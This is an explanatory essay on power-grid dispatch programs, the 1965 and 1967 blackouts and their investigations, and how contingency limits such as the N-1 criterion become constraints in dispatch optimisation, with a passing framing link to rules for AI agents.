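# How the rules for automated controllers grow through incident investigation, from power-grid dispatch to AI agents

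## What a dispatch program does and where its limits are written

Economic dispatch is the task of choosing how much power each running plant produces so that together the plants meet demand at the lowest cost. Grid operators use a dispatch program, software that solves this problem every few minutes within limits set by people. Some of these limits are physical, such as a plant's maximum output or the amount of power a line can carry. Others were added after investigators worked out why part of a grid had lost power, to prevent the same failure from happening again. Rules for aircraft, share-trading systems, driverless cars and AI agents have been added in much the same way. AI agents are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks, for example by running code or changing files.

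### How a grid stays up, and how it fails

Grids store almost no electricity, although batteries are a growing exception, so plants must generate most of it at the instant customers use it. North America has four large grids, known as interconnections, and within each one the generators turn in step. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's reliability standards. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) treats an interconnection as a single machine whose speed is its frequency, normally 60 cycles a second. Frequency falls when customers draw more power than the plants supply and rises when they draw less.

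When a large generator fails, frequency drops across the whole interconnection. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff guide from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves and enforces NERC's standards, gives the example of a failure in Kentucky. Frequency dips from Miami to Toronto, and generators across the eastern grid each raise their output a little to make up the loss. They can do so only if some of them were running below their maximum. That spare capability is the operating reserve, and it is commonly measured against the size of the largest single unit. NERC compares an isolated grid to a town waterworks, which needs a standby pump as big as its largest running one to maintain the water level if that pump breaks. If the reserve runs out, frequency keeps falling, which may damage turbine blades, and automatic devices start load shedding, deliberately disconnecting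 some customers to save the rest of the system.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current through the wires, depends more on local conditions. Maintaining it requires reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage but does no net work. FERC borrows an analogy in which three people move a large ball sideways across a slope. Two push it along while the third, who represents reactive power, keeps it from rolling downhill. The third person doesn't move the ball forward, but the other two couldn't get it across without that help. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so it has to come from nearby equipment. If there is too little, voltage drops and, in extreme cases, collapses.

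Nobody can steer power through transmission lines with a valve. It divides among all the available paths, with more going where the impedance (the opposition to alternating current) is lower. A loaded line heats up, expands and sags towards whatever is underneath. Each line therefore has a rating, the most it may carry, often with a higher emergency rating that applies for only a few hours. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that operators keep lines below their ratings mainly by changing how much each plant produces. The dispatch program, which was meant to save money, therefore also became a safety control.

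If a line touches a tree, or lightning strikes it, a protective relay responds. This device automatically disconnects equipment when a measured quantity passes a set value, and it can act in less than a tenth of a second. Relays save equipment from burning out, but they can also spread a blackout.

Suppose three identical parallel lines are each rated for 500 megawatts and carrying 400. If a relay disconnects one, its power shifts to the other two immediately, without any command, and each now carries 600. They heat up and sag, voltage drops, and if their relays disconnect them too, the power shifts again to lines further away. Engineers call this a cascade, in which each loss overloads or destabilises what remains. The Task Force found that common relays, which respond to high current and low voltage, cannot distinguish a short circuit from the conditions inside a cascade, so they keep disconnecting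 lines that have no fault. In 2003 a cascade spread from Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario within seven minutes, and no operator can stop one by hand once it has begun. The main defence is to leave spare capacity beforehand. Under the N-1 criterion, the grid must stay within safe limits after the loss of any single important element.

### The problem the program solves

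Let $P_i$ be the output of plant $i$ in megawatts, $C_i(P_i)$ the hourly cost of running it at that output, and $D$ the demand. In its plain form, leaving out the wires and the energy lost in them, economic dispatch is

$$\min_{P_1,\dots,P_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i(P_i)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i = D, \qquad P_i^{\min} \le P_i \le P_i^{\max} \quad \text{for every plant } i.$$

The goal is to minimize the sum of costs. The conditions under the sum are constraints, which the answer must satisfy even if that raises the total cost.

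Suppose a dispatch program has two plants to meet a demand of 700 megawatts. Plant A produces at \$20 per megawatt-hour and can run at 100 to 500 megawatts, while plant B produces at \$50 and can run at 50 to 400. The cheapest solution runs A at its maximum of 500 and B at 200, for \$20,000 an hour. *An introduction to optimal power flow* (Frank and Rebennack, 2016) describes real cost curves as typically quadratic, so the cost of each additional megawatt changes with output. The program then shifts output from the plant where the next megawatt costs more to the plant where it costs less, until those costs are equal or one plant reaches a limit.

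A dispatch program minimises cost by shifting output towards the cheaper option until doing so stops saving money, which often happens only at a limit. The solution therefore tends to lie at the edge of what the constraints permit, and a hazard that nobody has written down as a constraint doesn't restrict it.

Plant A may reach its customers over a single line rated at 400 megawatts. The formula above doesn't include lines, so the program will still send 500. With the condition $P_A \le 400$ added, the program takes 400 from A and 300 from B, at \$23,000 an hour, and loads the line to exactly its rating. The constraint adds \$3,000 an hour. Adding a constraint can raise the lowest cost or leave it unchanged, but never reduce it, a point Frank and Rebennack make about the constraints that guard against lost equipment. In tests that FERC published in 2013, on standard networks of 14 to 118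 nodes, limits on line current raised costs by up to 25 percent and made the problem take 2 to 20 times as long to solve. The testers chose limits tight enough to rule out the original optimum, so the figures show how large the effect can be, not the average effect.

The Joint Board for the PJM/MISO Region's *Report on Security Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2006) describes the work in two stages. (PJM and MISO run the grid in much of the Mid-Atlantic and the Midwest, and the board brought together their state regulators under a FERC commissioner.) A day ahead, operators use forecasts of demand and weather to choose which plants to switch on for each hour. On the day, the program sets the output of the running plants, normally every five minutes. Faster automatic controls follow the small changes in between.

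The program uses a simplified model of the grid. According to Frank and Rebennack, almost all practical versions replace the power flow equations with a linear approximation. The approximation is fast and reliable, but it can be quite inaccurate for heavily loaded lines and cannot handle reactive power. The Joint Board for the PJM/MISO Region noted that some day-ahead software modelled the entire transmission network, while other packages included only selected limits to make the problem easier to solve. What goes into the program therefore depends partly on what can be computed, and limits left out of it have to be written somewhere else.

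### Four places to write a limit

A limit on how the grid runs can be written into the dispatch optimisation itself, the numerical operating limits that people enter into it, the settings of devices that act without it, or the duties of operators and companies. A grid's constraint set is all the limits in force across these four places.

Inside the optimisation, a limit is an extra line of mathematics. PJM (2024) lists a reserve requirement among the constraints of its dispatch program, alongside power balance, transmission limits and the limits of individual plants. A simple version is

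$$\sum_{i} P_i^{\max} - \sum_{i} P_i \;\ge\; R,$$

where the sums run over the plants that are switched on and $R$ is the reserve that the operator requires. Plants A and B can produce 900 megawatts between them, so at a demand of 700 they have 200 to spare. Set $R$ at 500, enough to cover the loss of A at full output, and no setting of the two plants will do. The operator has to start a third plant of at least 300 megawatts, however expensive it is.

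To limit the flow on a line, a dispatch program needs a figure for what the line can carry, which comes from the line's owner. The Task Force that investigated the 2003 blackout found that the Ohio utility FirstEnergy was using a rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (megawatts with reactive power counted in) for its Sammis-Star line, in both normal conditions and emergencies. PJM, MISO and the neighbouring utility AEP were using 950 for normal conditions and 1,076 for emergencies. When the Task Force reported, it had not established when or why the ratings diverged. A flow of 1,200 would have been within FirstEnergy's limit but above the emergency limit used by the other three, even if all four had used the same software.

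Numerical limits can also account for hazards that the program cannot calculate. Its linear approximation leaves out reactive power, so it cannot show whether losing a line would make voltage collapse. Engineers study that risk separately and express the result as a cap on the megawatts that may cross a set of lines, which the program can enforce without modeling voltage.

Device settings matter because five minutes is at least three thousand times as long as a relay needs to act. The most common relay on transmission lines divides the voltage it measures by the current. If the result, called the apparent impedance, stays below a set value for a set time, the relay disconnects the line. The relay has several such settings, called zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 percent of the line and acts without delay. Zone 3 reaches well past the far end, as a backup in case equipment there fails,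 and waits longer. If voltage falls by 20 percent while current rises by 60 percent, the apparent impedance halves, and a far-reaching zone 3 setting may disconnect a line that has no fault on it. In effect, the setting limits how much the line can carry under stress, and an engineer can change that limit without changing the dispatch program.

Companies and operators are responsible for what neither software nor relays can do, such as cutting trees. A federal standard requires owners of high-voltage lines, typically those of 200 kilovolts and above, to manage nearby vegetation. After losing a line or a plant, operators must generally return the grid within 30 minutes to a state in which it could survive the next loss.

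The limits in these places depend on one another. A line's rating assumes a certain clearance under the sagging wire. If the owner has let trees grow into that space, a flow that satisfies every constraint in the program can still cause a short circuit. Tightening the program's constraints to make up for untrimmed trees would be expensive.

### From failure to enforced rule

Rules have reached all four places through the same loop, in which a failure is investigated, the finding becomes a rule, and the rule is enforced. In this method, which can be called failure-driven specification, people write a controller's constraints one at a time, each in response to an investigated failure. Many constraints have other origins, such as the physical limit that prevents a 500-megawatt plant from producing 600 megawatts.

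The US grid now has a set process for turning incident findings into rules, which FERC describes. After a serious outage, staff of FERC, NERC and NERC's regional bodies usually hold a joint inquiry to find the causes, which can lead to a separate investigation of whether anyone broke a standard. If the findings point to a gap in the standards, a drafting team made up mostly of industry volunteers writes a new text, and NERC puts it out for at least 45 days of public comment. NERC's registered utilities, many of which the standard will bind, then vote on it. To pass, at least 75 percent of the pool must vote and a two-thirds weighted majority must approve. NERC's board can adopt or reject the result but not amend it. FERC can approve it, send it back, or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot write the standard itself. The process typically takes a year or more, though it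 can take as little as four months.

The last step is enforcement, with penalties of up to \$1 million per violation per day, a limit that rises with inflation. FERC first penalised a breach of the standards after a 2008 blackout in Florida. A fault had occurred while workers were diagnosing a switch and both levels of relay protection were out of service. The utility, Florida Power & Light, settled for \$25 million, including \$5 million that it spent on making its own system more reliable. It also agreed to improve its training and its compliance with the standards. None of these improvements adds a constraint to a dispatch program.

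## The 1965 blackout and the rules its investigators asked for

The United States had no such process on November 9, 1965, when a failure near Niagara Falls blacked out much of Ontario, New York and New England. About 30 million people lost power, some for more than 13 hours. That evening, President Lyndon Johnson ordered the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, to investigate. It reported on December 6 with 19 recommendations (Federal Power Commission, 1965). The commission said it had no specific responsibility for the reliability of the interstate grid, and it could not make utilities follow its advice.

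The investigators needed six days to find where the blackout began. Each utility had checked its own equipment and found nothing broken. The investigators compared charts of frequency and power flow from across the region, and early on November 15 they concluded that only a sudden reversal of the power flow at Niagara could explain them. A protective relay in Ontario had disconnected a line with no fault on it, as its setting required.

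### How an earlier fix started the blackout

The relay belonged to Ontario Hydro, the province's public utility. Its Sir Adam Beck No. 2 plant, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, sent hydroelectric power towards Toronto over five lines. In 1951 the utility installed a backup relay on each line in case the main relays failed. In 1956 one of the lines had a fault, and its circuit breaker (the switch a relay operates) didn't open. Beck lost all its generation, and the outage spread through Ontario and north-western New York.

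Ontario Hydro reviewed its backup protection and in January 1963 modified the relays so that they would also act if a breaker stuck at Beck or at Burlington, further down the line. To detect faults that far away, the relays had to respond at a power level well below what the lines could carry, much as a far-reaching zone 3 setting does. Ontario Hydro set them at about 375 megawatts. The lines carried much less than that in 1963, so the new setting did not interfere with normal operation.

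Flows then grew because Ontario Hydro's new Lakeview steam plant had emergency outages in 1965, the province imported more power from the United States to make up for them, and winter demand was approaching. By the late afternoon of November 9, the flow on one line averaged 356 megawatts, 95 percent of the relay's 375-megawatt setting. The system's operators did not know about this limit, which existed only as a device setting. The Commission attributed the last few megawatts to ordinary fluctuation, though its engineers recorded that equipment on the St. Lawrence River had just adjusted the flow between Ontario and New York.

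At 5:16:11 p.m. the relay disconnected the line, and its power shifted to the other four. Joseph Swidler, the Commission's chairman, testified that about 1,060 megawatts had been going north from Beck and about 470 from the United States had been using the same lines (House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, *Northeast Power Failure*, 1966). Divided among four lines, the total of about 1,530 megawatts comes to about 380 each, slightly over the relay setting. All four disconnected within about two and a half seconds.

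The wires could have carried more power than the relay settings allowed, so an engineer who checked the loss of one line against the wires' capacity would probably have found no problem. Checking it against the relay settings would have shown that losing one line could disconnect all five.

Swidler told the House subcommittee that extra protection against one hazard "in itself led to another". The 1963 setting dealt with a breaker failure that had happened and at first left a wide margin, so it was not careless. But it was safe only while flows stayed low, and no procedure required anyone to check the setting against the flows as they grew.

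### Two plants that lost their lines

After the lines to Toronto opened, about 1,500 megawatts reversed direction and surged into New York. Generators on both sides of the river at Niagara sped up and fell out of step with the rest of the network. Half a second after the last Beck line opened, relays cut the connection between Ontario and New York on the St. Lawrence River. At 0.9 seconds, the main lines across New York State opened between Rochester and Syracuse. Within four seconds of the first relay operation, the network had split into four isolated areas, plus Maine and part of New Hampshire, which kept power.

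One of the four areas surrounded a hydroelectric plant on the St. Lawrence that belonged to New York's state power authority. Its designers had considered the loss of its lines to Canada a reasonable contingency, a possible sudden loss of equipment that they should prepare for. When the lines linking the plant to the rest of New York opened as well, automatic controls disconnected five of its 16 generators. This prevented a surge that the Commission thought would probably have blacked out the surrounding area. The other 11 kept supplying aluminium works, a General Motors factory, the city of Plattsburgh and its air base.

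The Beck generators had no such controls. The Federal Power Commission called the simultaneous loss of the five northern lines "unanticipated" at Niagara, and Swidler said none of the utilities' stability studies had included it. The area around Niagara therefore began with far too much generation. Frequency rose, and steam plants shut down to protect their turbine blades. At Beck, the hydraulic machinery controlling the water flow used up its oil pressure following the swings, and ten generating units shut down within two minutes. The area now had too little power, and its frequency fell.

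Large customers nearby also helped St. Lawrence, so the comparison does not show how much difference planning made by itself. Still, the plant's survival depended on a control that someone had installed for roughly this situation.

But disconnecting generators is not always safe. On June 5, 1967, a similar control contributed to a blackout that affected about 13 million people in the mid-Atlantic states. Lee White, by then the Commission's chairman, gave a preliminary account the next morning in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Mid-Atlantic Power Failure of June 5, 1967* (1967). A line in Pennsylvania had developed a fault and disconnected. To keep power from surging onto other lines, the controls automatically cut off the Muddy Run plant, which was producing 440 megawatts. As far as White's engineers could tell, losing that generation caused the instability that blacked out the eastern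 part of the system. The arrangement was temporary, meant to last until a new line went into service later that summer.

### Enough reserve, but too slow

New York City and most of New England still had power four seconds after the first line opened in 1965. The part of upstate New York still connected to them was about 1,100 megawatts short. Plants in New England and south-eastern New York had about 1,650 megawatts of spinning reserve, which is spare capacity on generators already running. That was enough to cover the shortfall, but most of it was in steam plants, which need time to burn more fuel and raise more steam.

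The utility serving New York City, Consolidated Edison, had 47 steam units running and about 1,100 megawatts in reserve, some 350 of them in one machine, Ravenswood No. 3. It added about 80 megawatts in four or five minutes and had reached 110 when the system broke down. Meanwhile, the additional load on Consolidated Edison had grown from between 600 and 800 megawatts to well over 1,000. As frequency fell, the boilers' electric pumps slowed down, so the plants could produce less steam just when they needed more. Operators shut the plants down one after another to protect the machinery. By 5:28 p.m., 12 minutes after the relay operated, the city was dark.

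The simple reserve constraint, maximum output minus current output, would have counted all 350 megawatts at Ravenswood. A better version counts only what each plant can add in the time available:

$$\sum_i \min\!\left(P_i^{\max}-P_i,\; r_i\,\tau\right)\;\ge\; R.$$

Here $r_i$ is how fast plant $i$ can raise its output, in megawatts per minute, and $\tau$ is the number of minutes before the power is needed. With $\tau$ at about five minutes, Ravenswood counts for roughly 80 megawatts. This version also favours spreading the reserve over many machines, because they can all raise their output at once.

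Consolidated Edison's operator could also have shed load or cut the ties, the lines that connected the company to its neighbours. According to Invention & Technology's *Learning from the Big Blackouts*, pushing eight buttons would have cut the ties. The operator had full authority to take either step, but the instructions for using that authority conflicted.

The industry's interconnection committee had approved an emergency guide in July 1964. Under the guide, "a prime consideration" in a disturbance was "to maintain parallel operation", which means staying connected. Operators could also open an overloaded tie if the overload was intolerable and endangered equipment. Neither the guide nor Consolidated Edison's own orders gave a frequency at which to cut a tie or drop customers. The company had once held the system together by staying connected through a period of low frequency, so the operator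 had some reason to wait. He eventually tried to cut the ties draining power upstate, but it was too late to prevent the blackout in the city.

Disconnecting early could have made matters worse for other utilities. Long Island's utility cut its tie at about 5:23 p.m. to save itself, which took away power it had been sending to Consolidated Edison. Long Island then went dark anyway. Some areas, mainly in Connecticut, isolated themselves in time, kept about 500 megawatts of demand supplied, and later helped to restart their neighbours. The Commission concluded that utilities had to agree in advance on when each would stop helping the others. Its panel of experts proposed standing instructions tied to a predetermined frequency, which would leave much less to the operator's judgement.

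### Five recommendations and what became of them

The Commission's 19 recommendations included hand cranks for stalled lifts and a way to pump petrol without mains electricity. Five others dealt with relay settings, load shedding, reserves, planning studies and the balance between security and cost. None of these five directly added a constraint to a dispatch program. Utilities were only just beginning to adopt computerised dispatch. Consolidated Edison expected its dispatch computer in 1966, and the upstate utility Niagara Mohawk had one on order.

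**Relay settings.** Recommendation 6 was that companies check the relays on major equipment immediately and review them often "in the light of changing circumstances". Ontario Hydro raised the settings on the Beck lines within days, as Invention & Technology recounts, and utilities across the border added relays to disconnect if another surge came from Ontario. These changes guarded against a repeat of the same accident. Regular review could have caught the mismatch at Beck between 1963 and 1965, but the Commission had no authority to require it.

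In Recommendation 11, the Commission said only that load shedding might have prevented the complete collapse and that utilities should consider it. Consolidated Edison would have had to drop about a fifth of its load within minutes to offset the extra burden entirely. That is difficult to do by hand, so in practice utilities following the recommendation would likely have used relays set to drop load automatically when frequency fell below a chosen level.

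Utilities in the Midwest had already set up automatic load shedding after a blackout earlier that year. On January 28, 1965, a wire came loose during maintenance at a South Dakota power plant, a relay operated when it should not have, and about two million customers in six states lost power. Operators tried to shed load manually, but they acted too late and shed too little. When the Northeast blackout happened less than ten months later, the north-eastern utilities had no common rule for when to shed load, and Consolidated Edison had no frequency threshold for it.

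Professional custom was part of the obstacle. Swidler later described the old rule as "never forsake load until the ship goes down". Invention & Technology reports that all the major north-eastern utilities installed automatic load shedding within two years of the blackout. Adoption was slower further south. When the mid-Atlantic system failed in June 1967, only one of the 12 members of its power pool, Jersey Central, could drop load automatically. The pool's dispatchers ordered a 5 percent voltage cut to reduce demand, but the cut took effect too late. White told the Senate Committee on Commerce that automatic load shedding had by then carried southern California through a similar shortage. In the Midwest and the Northeast, at least, utilities adopted the safeguard widely only after a blackout of their own. By the mid-1980s it was standard across the country.

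**The speed of reserves.** Recommendation 9 asked utilities to consider how quickly a plant could respond when deciding whether to build it. This applied to planning, but the same idea could also constrain dispatch, as in the formula above. Utilities bought gas turbines, which start much faster than steam plants. Consolidated Edison alone bought 32 megawatts of them within two months, mainly as backup power for its stations. That was about 3 percent of the 1,100 megawatts missing on the night of the blackout, so the purchase helped far more with restarting the system than with keeping it running.

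The Commission could not guarantee even the amount of reserve. White testified that the mid-Atlantic pool should have had 10 to 15 percent in reserve but would probably have no more than about 3.5 percent, with two large new generating units behind schedule.

To test a planned grid, engineers choose a list of contingencies and simulate each one. If a simulation shows trouble, they add equipment or limit the flow on certain lines. They do neither for a contingency they left off the list. In recommendation 5, the Commission called for new studies with "more stringent assumptions as to credible incidents". The recommendation applied to planners, but the results of their studies could become numerical operating limits and, later, constraints that a dispatch program enforces for each contingency on the list.

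The studies began at once. The two largest manufacturers of electrical equipment offered their computers, and a panel of engineers advised the Commission on what to test. Longer lists of tests could not solve everything, because no program of the time could follow a disturbance from start to finish. Engineers usually studied the first second, before the controls on generators could respond, and the steady state that followed much later. New York City's collapse happened between these two periods, over several minutes in which boilers, pumps and operators all affected the outcome.

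In recommendation 8, the Commission asked power-system designers to give security "heavy weighting" when cost and reliability conflicted. This made security part of the design goal rather than a constraint, so a designer could still trade it away for a large enough saving. The Commission gave no figure for the weighting, so nobody could check whether a company had complied.

Twenty years later, according to Invention & Technology, NERC found that transmission systems were "heavily loaded a high percentage of the time" to carry as much cheap power as possible between regions, which made them more vulnerable. Utilities had also strengthened the grid, and New York's could carry about three times as much power across the state as in 1965. Elsewhere, some of the added capability came from complicated protective schemes that let engineers load lines up to their limits. NERC warned that these schemes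 had increased the chance of a malfunction.

Johnson (1965), in *Statement by the President in Response to Federal Power Commission Report*, wanted widespread failures to become "not only improbable but impossible". The Commission, however, wrote that there could be no absolute assurance against another outage of the same size.

### The 1967 report and the founding of NERC

When the Commission surveyed utilities four days after the blackout, most saw no reason to modify their systems or connections until further studies were complete. The Connecticut and western Massachusetts group considered its design sound. In January 1966 the Commission set up national and regional advisory committees on reliability, with members drawn largely from the industry and including state regulators.

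The result was the Federal Power Commission's *Prevention of power failures* (1967), a three-volume report with 34 recommendations, published twenty months after the blackout. According to Friedlander's (1968) summary, also titled *Prevention of power failures*, the report called for utilities to coordinate how they planned and operated the bulk power system. An industry advisory committee wrote the second volume, so companies that would have to act on the advice helped write it.

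Engineers and politicians had been arguing since 1965 over whether power systems should be more closely connected. The blackout had stopped at Maine and at the borders of Pennsylvania and New Jersey, where weak ties broke before the failure could spread to neighbouring systems. One Midwestern utility executive warned that a national grid could mean a national blackout. Supporters of strong ties replied that they let a utility in trouble draw on the reserves of many others, and that relays could still cut the ties in an extreme surge.

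White argued for stronger connections before the Senate Committee on Commerce. In 1965 the mid-Atlantic pool had spare generation that might have helped New York City, but the lines between the two could not carry it. In June 1967 Consolidated Edison had spare power for the mid-Atlantic, and the same lines were again too weak. White acknowledged that nobody could be certain a stronger link would have saved New York. Over ten years, though, the mid-Atlantic pool had suddenly lost some 150 generating units without cutting off any customers, because other plants on the network made up the difference. Such successes rarely make the news, which makes connection harder to defend in public. The Commission's investigators favored more and stronger ties.

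White also wanted a law. In 1967 the Commission could order utilities to connect in limited situations but had almost no other power over reliability. Three days after the mid-Atlantic blackout, it sent Congress a draft Electric Power Reliability Act, which Congress did not pass. The industry instead founded NERC in 1968 as a voluntary council. Utilities in the United States and southern Canada eventually formed nine reliability regions under it, which coordinated plans for generation, transmission and the connections between them. NERC could write criteria and urge its members to follow them, but had no legal power to penalise those that didn't. The standards became mandatory only after the 2003 blackout.

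## How the loss of a line became a constraint in the dispatch calculation

In 1965 the Federal Power Commission asked for studies of more severe failures, which meant engineers had to run simulations. A dispatch program cannot use a simulation directly, because its constraints must be written as inequalities in the outputs of the plants. For the loss of a line, engineers can derive that inequality with a little algebra. Security-constrained dispatch is economic dispatch with such constraints added, so that the grid stays safe after each contingency on a list.

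### From a lost line to an inequality

The linear approximation in most dispatch programs, which engineers call DC power flow although the grid runs on alternating current, holds voltage at its normal level everywhere and leaves out losses. The flow on a line is then proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends, meaning how far the alternating wave at one end runs ahead of the wave at the other. Every equation in the model is linear, so each extra megawatt from a plant changes the flow on each line by a fixed amount:

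$$f_\ell=\sum_i H_{\ell i}P_i-\sum_k H_{\ell k}D_k.$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the flow on line $\ell$, $P_i$ is the output of plant $i$, and $D_k$ is the demand at place $k$. The shift factor $H$ is the change in the flow on line $\ell$ when one more megawatt enters the grid at a given location and a fixed reference point absorbs it. It depends only on the lines' connections and impedances, and it can be negative because power from one plant may run against the existing flow.

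Now suppose line $c$ disconnects. Its power moves to other lines, and a fixed fraction $L_{\ell c}$ of it goes to line $\ell$:

$$f_\ell^{(c)}=f_\ell+L_{\ell c}\,f_c.$$

Engineers call this fraction the line outage distribution factor, and they can find it without solving the whole network again. They leave line $c$ in the model, inject an extra $T$ megawatts at its starting end and withdraw the same amount at its far end. They choose $T$ so that line $c$ carries exactly the injected power and nothing else. The rest of the grid then exchanges no power with line $c$, just as if the line had gone. Let $h_\ell$ be the share of such a transfer that flows on line $\ell$, and $h_c$ the share that flows on line $c$ itself. Then $f_c+h_cT=T$, which gives $T=f_c/(1-h_c)$ and

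$$L_{\ell c}=\frac{h_\ell}{1-h_c}.$$

With five identical parallel lines, roughly the arrangement at Beck in 1965, each line carries a fifth of any transfer. If one is lost, the formula gives $\tfrac15\div\tfrac45=\tfrac14$, so each remaining line picks up a quarter of the lost flow. If line $c$ is the only path between two parts of the grid, no other line can pick up its flow. In that case $h_c$ equals 1 and the formula divides by zero.

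The N-1 criterion for lines is now a list of inequalities. With $E_\ell$ as the emergency rating of line $\ell$,

$$-E_\ell\;\le\; f_\ell+L_{\ell c}f_c\;\le\; E_\ell\qquad\text{for every monitored line }\ell\text{ and every contingency }c.$$

Both flows are linear in the plant outputs, so the expression is too. Engineers can calculate every coefficient before the program runs, and the program handles the possible loss of a line like any other limit. The loss of a plant $g$ works similarly. If plant $j$ makes up a share $a_j$ of the missing output, the flow on line $\ell$ becomes $f_\ell+(\sum_j a_jH_{\ell j}-H_{\ell g})P_g$.

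Frank and Rebennack give a more general version that does not depend on the linear approximation. It repeats the network equations for each contingency, with separate voltages and flows, and requires one set of dispatch decisions to work in all of them.

The number of constraints grows quickly with the size of the grid. With $M$ monitored lines and $K$ contingencies, there are up to $M\times K$ contingency limits on top of the $M$ ordinary ones. A grid of 100 lines, each monitored and liable to fail, has 100 × 99 = 9,900 contingency limits, one for each of the 99 lines that remain after each failure. A grid of 10,000 lines has almost 100 million. Guarding against the loss of any two lines together would take 485,100 limits on the smaller grid and about 500 billion on the larger one.

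Hardly any of these constraints came from an actual failure. Once people accept the general rule, a computer can write the constraint for a line that has never been out of service. Failure-driven specification would take a very long time to produce the same list.

### A city with two lines

A hypothetical city needs 900 megawatts. Remote plants can supply up to 1,000 at \$20 per megawatt-hour, and local plants up to 600 at \$50. Two identical lines connect the remote plants to the city. Each can carry 500 megawatts normally and 600 in an emergency.

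Let $R$ be the remote output and $G$ the local output, so that $R+G=900$. Each line carries $R/2$. Without contingencies, the lines impose only the limit $R/2\le 500$, and the program takes all 900 megawatts from the remote plants. If one line then fails, the other has to carry all 900, which is 50% above its emergency rating. Its relay would probably disconnect it too, and the city would lose power because no local plants are producing.

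For two parallel lines, $L_{\ell c}$ is 1, so the N-1 constraint is $R/2+R/2\le 600$, or $R\le 600$. The program has to buy 300 megawatts locally.

| Rule | Remote (MW) | Local (MW) | Cost per hour | Surviving line after one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contingencies | 900 | 0 | \$18,000 | 900 MW, against a limit of 600 |
| N-1, no action after the loss | 600 | 300 | \$27,000 | 600 MW |
| N-1, with 15 minutes to act | 700 | 200 | \$24,000 | 700 MW, then 600 |
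| Loss of both lines, no action after it | 0 | 600 | \$30,000, with 300 MW of demand unserved | None left |

Under N-1 each line normally carries 300 megawatts, only 60 percent of its ordinary rating. The unused capacity looks like waste to a company watching its costs. The extra \$9,000 an hour would come to about \$79 million over a year of constant demand. Whether that is worth paying depends on how often a line fails and how much a blackout costs the city. The calculation includes neither number, so the dispatch would be the same whether a line fails every month or once in fifty years.

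Frank and Rebennack argue that contingencies can be left out of the cost because they are improbable and brief. The thesis *Sequential Quadratic Programming-Based Contingency Constrained Optimal Power Flow* instead minimises the cost of normal operation plus the expected cost of recovering from outages, which requires estimating how likely the outages are.

### Acting before or after the loss

The \$27,000 dispatch is preventive: the grid is already in a safe position when the line fails, and nobody needs to change any plant's output. Corrective action leaves part of the work until afterwards. Suppose that either line can carry 700 megawatts for 15 minutes, and that local plants can add 100 megawatts in that time. Let $\Delta$ be the amount they add after a loss. The constraints become

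$$R\le 700,\qquad R-\Delta\le 600,\qquad 0\le\Delta\le 100.$$

The program now schedules 700 megawatts of imports and saves \$3,000 an hour compared with preventive dispatch. When a line fails, the local plants raise their output from 200 to 300 megawatts, the remote plants cut theirs by the same amount, and the flow on the remaining line returns to 600 megawatts within the 15 minutes allowed.

The saving depends on the plants performing as promised. Consolidated Edison's reserve in 1965 was large enough on paper but responded too slowly. If the local plants add only 50, the line will still be carrying 650 when its time limit expires, and operators will have to disconnect customers or risk losing the line. Preventive dispatch costs more partly because it relies less on how plants respond after a failure.

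In the *Methods of Electric Power Systems Analysis* lecture notes on security-constrained dispatch, Overbye writes that operators usually deal with possible line overloads before a contingency happens. They leave most reactive power control, and most of the rescheduling needed when a generator fails, until afterwards. Waiting is attractive because the action has to be paid for only if the contingency happens, which it usually doesn't.

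The same reasoning justifies looser limits after a contingency. Frank and Rebennack note that dispatch models typically let voltages fall further in an emergency than in normal operation, because operators immediately start restoring the normal limits. Even the strictest N-1 dispatch therefore relies on operators to act after the contingency.

If both lines failed, 300 megawatts of demand would go unserved, because local plants can produce only 600 megawatts. Few people would choose a purely preventive rule, which would disconnect those customers now and keep them disconnected to protect the city from an event that would disconnect them anyway. A corrective plan could let the local plants start from a lower output and shed 300 megawatts only when the lines fail, provided the plants and relays act quickly enough. Otherwise the city needs another line or more local plants, which no dispatch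 program can provide. Such a failure is plausible, since lightning disconnected two lines at once near New York City in 1977.

### Which losses go on the list

In practice, an N-1 list often contains every generator and every line whose loss leaves another path for the power. Frank and Rebennack exclude radial lines, which are the only connection to some part of the grid. If a radial line fails, the customers beyond it may lose power however the plants elsewhere are dispatched, so a constraint on dispatch would not help them.

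People have to decide what counts as a single loss. Two lines on the same towers are separate elements on a diagram, but one lightning strike can disconnect both. Engineers can add that pair to the contingency list as a single loss without adding every other pair. Identifying such cases takes local knowledge of towers, shared switches and relay settings, which the network equations do not contain.

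While designing a control system for the Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company, Dy Liacco (1967, *The Adaptive Reliability Control System*) had to choose which contingencies to check. He thought a single contingency never caused an emergency in a well-designed grid in its normal state, and two seldom did. Trouble usually came when another failure was added to two or more existing abnormalities. To keep those abnormalities from accumulating, he proposed checking the grid's current state against only the next contingency. He drew examples of dangerous states from operators' experience, engineering analysis and simulations.

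The Beck failure fits this account fairly well, since plant outages and growing flows had used up the margin before the relay acted.

Dy Liacco had considered ranking failures by probability and found the available methods of little use. They counted the ways a customer could lose every path to a power source, but ignored whether the remaining paths could carry the load. There were also too many combinations to calculate. D. N. Ewart of General Electric, commenting on the paper, thought this "too harsh", since the failure data that companies were collecting would be just as useful for estimating the risk of overloads or instability. Dy Liacco agreed that the methods could be applied in principle, but still expected a brute-force version to be impractical. N-1 avoids the argument by treating every loss on the list alike. This makes the rule easy to check, but it also lets whoever draws up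 the list judge which losses are probable enough to include without stating that judgement.

Software in modern control rooms works through a predefined list of possible losses, called contingencies. Jay Giri describes how it estimates the state of the whole grid every 10 to 30 seconds, then calculates what would happen after each loss. It ranks the contingencies by severity, and operators decide whether any needs immediate action. One screen in the room usually shows only these contingencies.

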